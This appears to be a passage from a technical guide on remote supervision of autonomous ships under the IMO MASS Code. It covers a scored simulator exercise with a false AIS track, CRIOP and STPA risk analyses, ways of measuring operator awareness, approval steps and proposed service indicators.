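Opponents of requiring sea experience can cite the simulator experiment in which neither gamers nor navigators did better overall at taking control. Sea experience did not stop the officers of the *Royal Majesty* from trusting a false position, and in the survey of emergency calls, more experienced masters did not respond faster. Officers may also have learned to depend on cues that a control room doesn't provide. They are already scarce, and if ships sail with smaller crews or none, fewer people will be able to gain sea experience. Air traffic controllers and drone operators are used to supervising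 from screens and could widen the pool of candidates.

The experiment can't support a general exemption. Participants had at most 60 seconds to respond to each event, so it did not test whether gamers could negotiate a passage with another crew or plan for weather hours ahead. The case for tacit knowledge is also weak, since it rests largely on accounts like those of the five ferry navigators. Even if the knowledge comes only from being at sea, nobody has shown that it takes 12 months rather than three. Josten calls for studies that compare traditional bridge crews with remote operators. IMO's provisional change would replace up to a quarter of a 12-month sea-time requirement with simulator training, which suggests that many governments are willing to give up some sea time but not most of it.

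For now, anyone who may take over navigation, and certainly any master, should have sea experience, because the legal duties are clear and the evidence for dropping this requirement is weak. A centre could still employ people from other fields to monitor sensors and data links, with a qualified operator responsible for the ship. Giving both groups the same realistic exercises would provide better evidence on whether to relax the requirement later.

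### A simulator exercise

In this example, the trainee supervises ship A, which is heading north at 12 knots, and ship B, which is far from land. A colleague at the next workstation is free to help. Another vessel is 6 nautical miles from ship A, bearing 045°. The traffic picture shows it steering 280° at 12 knots, so it would cross ahead with a closest distance of about 0.52 miles. The software sounds an alert only when that distance is below half a mile, so no alert sounds. The vessel is actually steering 270° and will collide with ship A in about 21 minutes. The software has taken the wrong course from the vessel's AIS broadcast.

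The events should follow a long quiet period, so that the trainee isn't waiting for them.

| Minute | Event | What the trainee should do | Evidence for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The wrong track appears, without an alert | Find that the course comes from AIS and start taking radar bearings | First radar bearing in the log by minute 3 |
| 2 | Salt on the lens blurs ship A's camera, and the image shows no vessel | Test the camera on a charted buoy within its normal range and disregard the empty image | Camera turned to the buoy; trainee reports the camera as unreliable |
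| 5 | An alert from ship B: a cooling pump has failed and the standby pump is running | Pass the alert to the colleague with the ship, the fault and the time available | Colleague repeats the message and accepts the alert within a minute |
| 6 | The radar bearing is still 045°, but would be about 043° if the track were right | Treat the encounter as a collision risk and turn ship A to starboard | Ship A starts to turn by minute 10 |
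| After the turn | The software is ready to resume the old route | Confirm the new heading and a changing bearing, inform the master, and check the software's next move before returning control | Log and sound recording |

By minute 6, the two possible bearings differ by less than 2°, which may not be enough for certainty. Under COLREG, that doubt is reason enough to turn. If ship A turns to 040° at minute 10, the vessels pass about 1.1 miles apart. At minute 16, the same turn leaves only about half a mile. (Both figures ignore the time the turn takes.)

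A trainee earns two points for each row, or one for acting late or incompletely. To pass, a trainee needs at least eight of the ten points and at least one in every row, so someone who makes the right turn by luck, without checking the track, fails. Whatever the total, a trainee also fails for turning to port across the other vessel's bow or letting the closest distance fall below half a mile. Without this rule, good communication about ship B could make up for a near-collision with ship A. The limits are illustrative, and a centre should first try them on operators whose competence it already knows.

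Trainees also need runs in which the track is correct. Someone who distrusts every track would do well in the faulty run, but would waste time and make unnecessary turns at work. The examiner should mix both kinds without saying which is which, and vary the fault, for example by swapping two tracks or delaying the data. One faulty run proves little, because a trainee who catches only half of such errors could easily catch that one. The same trainee would have a 12.5% chance of catching three in a row.

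## Judging whether the supervision works

An owner, assessor or administration has to judge whether whoever is on watch, with a given workstation and number of ships, will notice when the machine's picture of the situation is wrong and act in time. An operator who catches every fault in training has shown their own skill, but not that other operators would do the same under those conditions. A claim such as "An operator with six ships will find a false course early enough to turn" is specific enough to test, unlike "Operators maintain situational awareness".

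### Scenario Analysis with CRIOP

Before a workstation exists, the evidence has to come from analysis. CRIOP, short for Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis, is a method for checking whether a control centre can handle both routine work and emergencies. Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *CRIOP*, date its first version to 1990, when it served offshore oil and gas. It combines checklists with Scenario Analysis, in which a group talks through one event:

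1. Choose an accident or incident that the centre must be able to handle. The group can borrow ideas from events elsewhere, but SINTEF advises adapting them to the installation under analysis.
2. Plot the events in order of time, with a row for each actor, such as the software, the operator and the other vessel.
3. At each event that involves the operator, ask what could go wrong. Can the operator observe the deviation, interpret it, decide what to do and carry out the decision?
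4. Record the weak points, meaning anything in the design, procedures or staffing that could stop the operator from succeeding.
5. Look for existing safeguards, propose missing ones and put them in an action plan.

According to SINTEF's *The CRIOP methodology step by step*, each scenario needs about one working day, and two or three scenarios are enough for a good indication of problems. The group needs to include people who operate such systems, and it needs the alarm strategy and the control room layout. SINTEF notes that a weak point doesn't always require a design change, because preparing the operators for it may be enough. An assessor should be wary of relying on preparation when the weak point is a lack of information, because training operators to check where a course comes from achieves little if the workstation doesn't show the source.

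### The *milliAmpere2* workshop

In *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) tried a shortened Scenario Analysis on a prototype workstation for *milliAmpere2*, a small passenger ferry for an urban canal. Twelve people, including the four-person design and engineering team, met online for two hours. They discussed one handover, in which the ferry stops because a partly submerged log is in its path, holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take manual control.

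The participants found weak points well beyond the screen:

- The description of the ferry's operation did not cover the remote operator's responsibilities, because the designers had planned for a safety operator on board. It did not state when the operator had to intervene.
- There was no overall plan for alarms, and a notification on the screen alone was not enough.
- Nobody had settled what happens after the ferry drops anchor, including who would fetch the passengers.
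- Messages appeared in the lower left corner instead of the centre, and the camera view did not mark the object that the software had detected.
- The operator had no system for reporting incidents and near-accidents.

According to Hoem and colleagues, the earlier hazard analysis included several of the hazards but missed these weak points. Testing the detection software would not have revealed most of the weak points either, because the software worked correctly in the scenario.

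The scenario's main gap is that the group never had to consider how an operator would notice an object the software had missed, because the ferry recognised the log and called for help. An assessor should require at least one scenario without an alert. The participants also worked from screenshots and had time to think, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. After reading the report, they all considered the results valid, but this doesn't show that the list was complete.

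A later workshop had the advantage of studying a ferry already in service. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025) worked with the ferry's operator to apply CRIOP to a possible remote operations centre for *Estelle*, which has sailed in Stockholm since 2023. One of the critical scenarios was a fire in the centre, which could affect every ship it supervises.

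### Accepting a false track: an analysis with STPA

Scenario Analysis is limited to what the group thinks of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is more systematic, and is one of the risk assessment methods that IMO refers to in chapter 7 of the MASS Code. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as a collision, and diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or too late.

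In one training exercise, the display shows another vessel steering 280° when it is actually on a collision course of 270°. The control action is "the operator accepts the track and lets the software act on it".

| Way of going wrong | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator rejects a correct track | A needless takeover, perhaps with a turn towards a third vessel |
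| Wrong | The operator accepts the false track | The ship holds its course towards a collision |
| Too early | The operator accepts the track before radar bearings can distinguish 270° from 280° | The check looks complete but has shown nothing |
| Too late | The operator accepts a correct track only after the deadline for a turn that depends on it | The ship turns with too little room |
| Prolonged | The operator still relies on an old check after the other vessel has turned | A track that was once correct becomes a false one |
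| Stopped too soon | The operator loses confidence halfway through a sound turn and steers back | The other crew sees two contradictory manoeuvres |

The analyst next looks for causes. In the second row, the display may not show that the course comes from AIS, the radar picture may be unavailable on a weak link, or the operator may be busy with another ship. Each cause leads to a requirement that someone can test:

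- The source of the course appears next to the course.
- Radar bearings remain available at the lowest link capacity at which the ship may sail.
- A named colleague takes the second ship within one minute. (The minute is an assumed figure.)

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* treats the switch to manual control as the main control action of an operator who only supervises, so the errors are an unnecessary, missed or mistimed takeover. This is too narrow for verification because an operator who accepts a false track does not change modes. An analyst who lists only mode changes could describe the missed takeover without examining the decision that led to it.

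STPA needs no accident statistics, which suits ships with little operating history, but it doesn't show how likely each row in the table above is. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Hoem and colleagues criticise a 2019 STPA study of two urban ferries for leaving out the control centre, and therefore the operator's possible mistakes. They suggest using STPA's questions within Scenario Analysis. An assessor could use the table in the third step of the CRIOP procedure.

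### Measuring awareness

Once a workstation or simulator exists, people can try to supervise with it. Researchers commonly use four kinds of measurement to answer different questions.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a frozen simulation | What the operator knows at that moment about the traffic, its meaning and what comes next | Whether the operator would have acted on it |
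| Self-rating | How clear and demanding the situation felt | Whether the operator's picture was right |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looked, when and for how long | Whether the operator understood what was there |
| Planted errors | Whether the operator found this kind of error in time | How the operator would deal with other kinds of error, or why one went unnoticed |

The engine-room and Danish fjord experiments both used frozen simulations. The examiner has to score the operator's answers against the true situation in the simulator. If the examiner used the display as the answer key, an operator who answered "280°" in the example above would get full marks for reading the display correctly, despite having a false picture of the traffic. Repeated questions also teach operators what to watch.

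Self-rating has a deeper problem. A widely used questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, combines three ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 7. An operator who has missed the false track finds the watch easy and rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 4, for a score of 8 (6 − 2 + 4). A colleague who has found the error and is working on it gives ratings of 5, 6 and 6, for a score of 5 (5 − 6 + 6). The first operator scores higher despite heading for a collision. These ratings are invented, but the students near Land's End showed a similar gap between opinion and performance. Self-ratings can show which screens people find confusing, but they can't replace measuring whether operators detect errors, because people cannot report an error they haven't noticed.

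Eye tracking is most informative when it shows that an operator did not look at something. An operator who never looked at the radar did not use it to check the track, but one who did look may still have missed the discrepancy, as in the engine-room experiment. Researchers also record brain activity, but the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists this mainly as a measure of workload, and an operator with a high workload may be concentrating on the wrong ship.

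Planted errors test the claim most directly, provided that the examiner also includes correct tracks. Suppose two operators each see 20 false and 20 correct tracks. Operator A rejects 18 of the false ones but also 8 of the correct ones. Operator B rejects 16 and 1. Signal detection theory measures how well each tells the two kinds apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of false tracks rejected) − *z*(share of correct tracks rejected)

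Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A scores about 1.5 and B about 2.5, so B discriminates better, but it misses twice as many false tracks. An approver needs both shares as well as *d′*, because a missed collision and an unnecessary turn are not equally serious.

The number of trials matters too. If operators find all *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

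1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 63% for 3 errors and 14% for 20, and it first falls below 5% at 59. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally difficult. A company can reach 59 by pooling its operators' results, but one operator who misses far more than the others may then go unnoticed.

### The approval steps

Chapter 6 of the MASS Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. IMO lists the documents for each step in annex 1. The last column contains suggestions for assessing supervision.

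| Step | Main documents | What to ask about supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations; first risk assessment | Who supervises each function, and when do they have to intervene? |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment; task allocation summary; plan for verification and validation | Does every unsafe act in the analysis have a test? |
| Testing, simulation and other methods | Test procedures and reports | Did operators face false tracks, silent failures and a second call? |
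| Final approval | Final design documents; summary of how the ship meets the agreed criteria | Which limits on ships, traffic or staffing do the results support? |
| Operation | Updated documents when something changes | Do the assumptions behind the approval still hold? |

The basic criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship (II/6.2). IMO gives no figure for how often a conventional bridge team would miss a false track, so the company and the administration have to agree on a benchmark. They could set it by giving bridge teams the same planted errors in a simulator.

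Under II/9.12.2, remote operators should take an active part in validation in "real-case scenarios" before the ship gets its certificates. IMO does not specify how many operators should take part, how experienced they should be or whether anything should go wrong in the scenarios. But under Annex 1, the test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs", such as a false AIS course. Engineers can test how the software responds to this input without an operator, but they need one at the workstation to test whether the supervision works.

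Simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A provisional certificate lets a ship operate during tests, in an area and for a period that the administration sets, with extra safeguards such as a different mode of operation or possibly a crew on board. The tests should not create new hazards, so staged collisions should be confined to the simulator. Sea trials can measure the actual communication delay and the time operators need to open a camera feed.

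### When the centre adds a second ship

A second ship may trigger a review (II/6.4.2), which should include new tests. This is because tests with one ship contain no overlapping calls, and participants in the takeover experiment did worse with three ships than with one. The company should repeat the planted-error tests with both ships active and a call from the second ship at the worst moment. It also needs to measure the time budget again, including the time it takes to pass a ship to a colleague.

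The certificate record for a remote operations centre has a space for restrictions, and IMO gives the human element and the number of control stations as examples. An administration could enter the largest number of ships per operator that the tests support. Without that limit, a centre could give an operator a third or fourth ship when nobody has tested whether one person can supervise that many.

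### What the logs have to contain

Logged data should be detailed enough to reconstruct a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions where applicable (II/9.10). The administration and accident investigators should get the data on request. The minimum storage period is 30 days, but annual surveys should include operational records as appropriate. A company that deleted everything after a month would have little to show at the survey, so companies should calculate their indicators monthly and keep the results, along with the full data for any encounter under review.

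To help judge the supervision, the log should also record what was on the operator's screen, which sources the operator opened and when each alert was acknowledged. IMO does not list these items. Without them, an investigator may be able to reconstruct the ship's track but not to tell whether the operator could have known that it was wrong.

### Proposed indicators for service

The four indicators below are proposals, and the MASS Code doesn't prescribe them.

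| Proposed indicator | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | Errors found before the deadline for action, divided by errors planted | People look harder when they expect a test |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the error to the operator's first report of it | An average leaves out errors that nobody found |
| Unnecessary overrides | Overrides in which a replay shows that the software's plan was safe, divided by all overrides | Hindsight; a low figure may mean that nobody dares to intervene |
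| Overlapping alerts | Alerts that arrive while the operator is dealing with another ship, divided by all alerts | Doesn't show how long the second ship waited |

Airport security offers a model for the first one. Its scanners can insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards that they were fake. Doing this on a live ship would be dangerous, because an operator might turn away from a false vessel into a real one. Secretly replacing a real ship on the screen with a simulated one would avoid that danger, but it conflicts with III/18.2.5, under which the centre should clearly indicate where control lies. It is safer to test the operator straight after an ordinary watch, on a copy of the workstation loaded with recorded traffic. Most runs should contain no error, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Even then, the operator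 knows it is a test and so probably performs better than at work.

A report of time to detection should also include the number of missed errors. If operators find seven of ten errors after an average of 2.3 minutes and never find the other three, reporting only the average leaves out the most important result.

A reviewer judging an override should see only what the operator could have seen at the time. A turn made because of a reasonable doubt under COLREG Rule 7 is not a mistake, even if the track later proves correct. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a study that combined logs of when and why operators switched to manual control with follow-up interviews. A centre could do the same on a small scale by recording a one-sentence reason after each override. The reviewer should also replay some encounters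 in which nobody intervened, because the override log doesn't show when operators should have intervened but didn't.

Overlapping calls are the easiest to count. With six ships and the call rate assumed earlier, one workstation would handle about 860 calls in 30 days, and another ship would call before about 190 of them (22%) had ended. If the real share is 35%, the calls last longer, come more often or cluster more than assumed in the staffing plan. The company can then give the operator fewer ships or add a relief operator before anyone misses a call.
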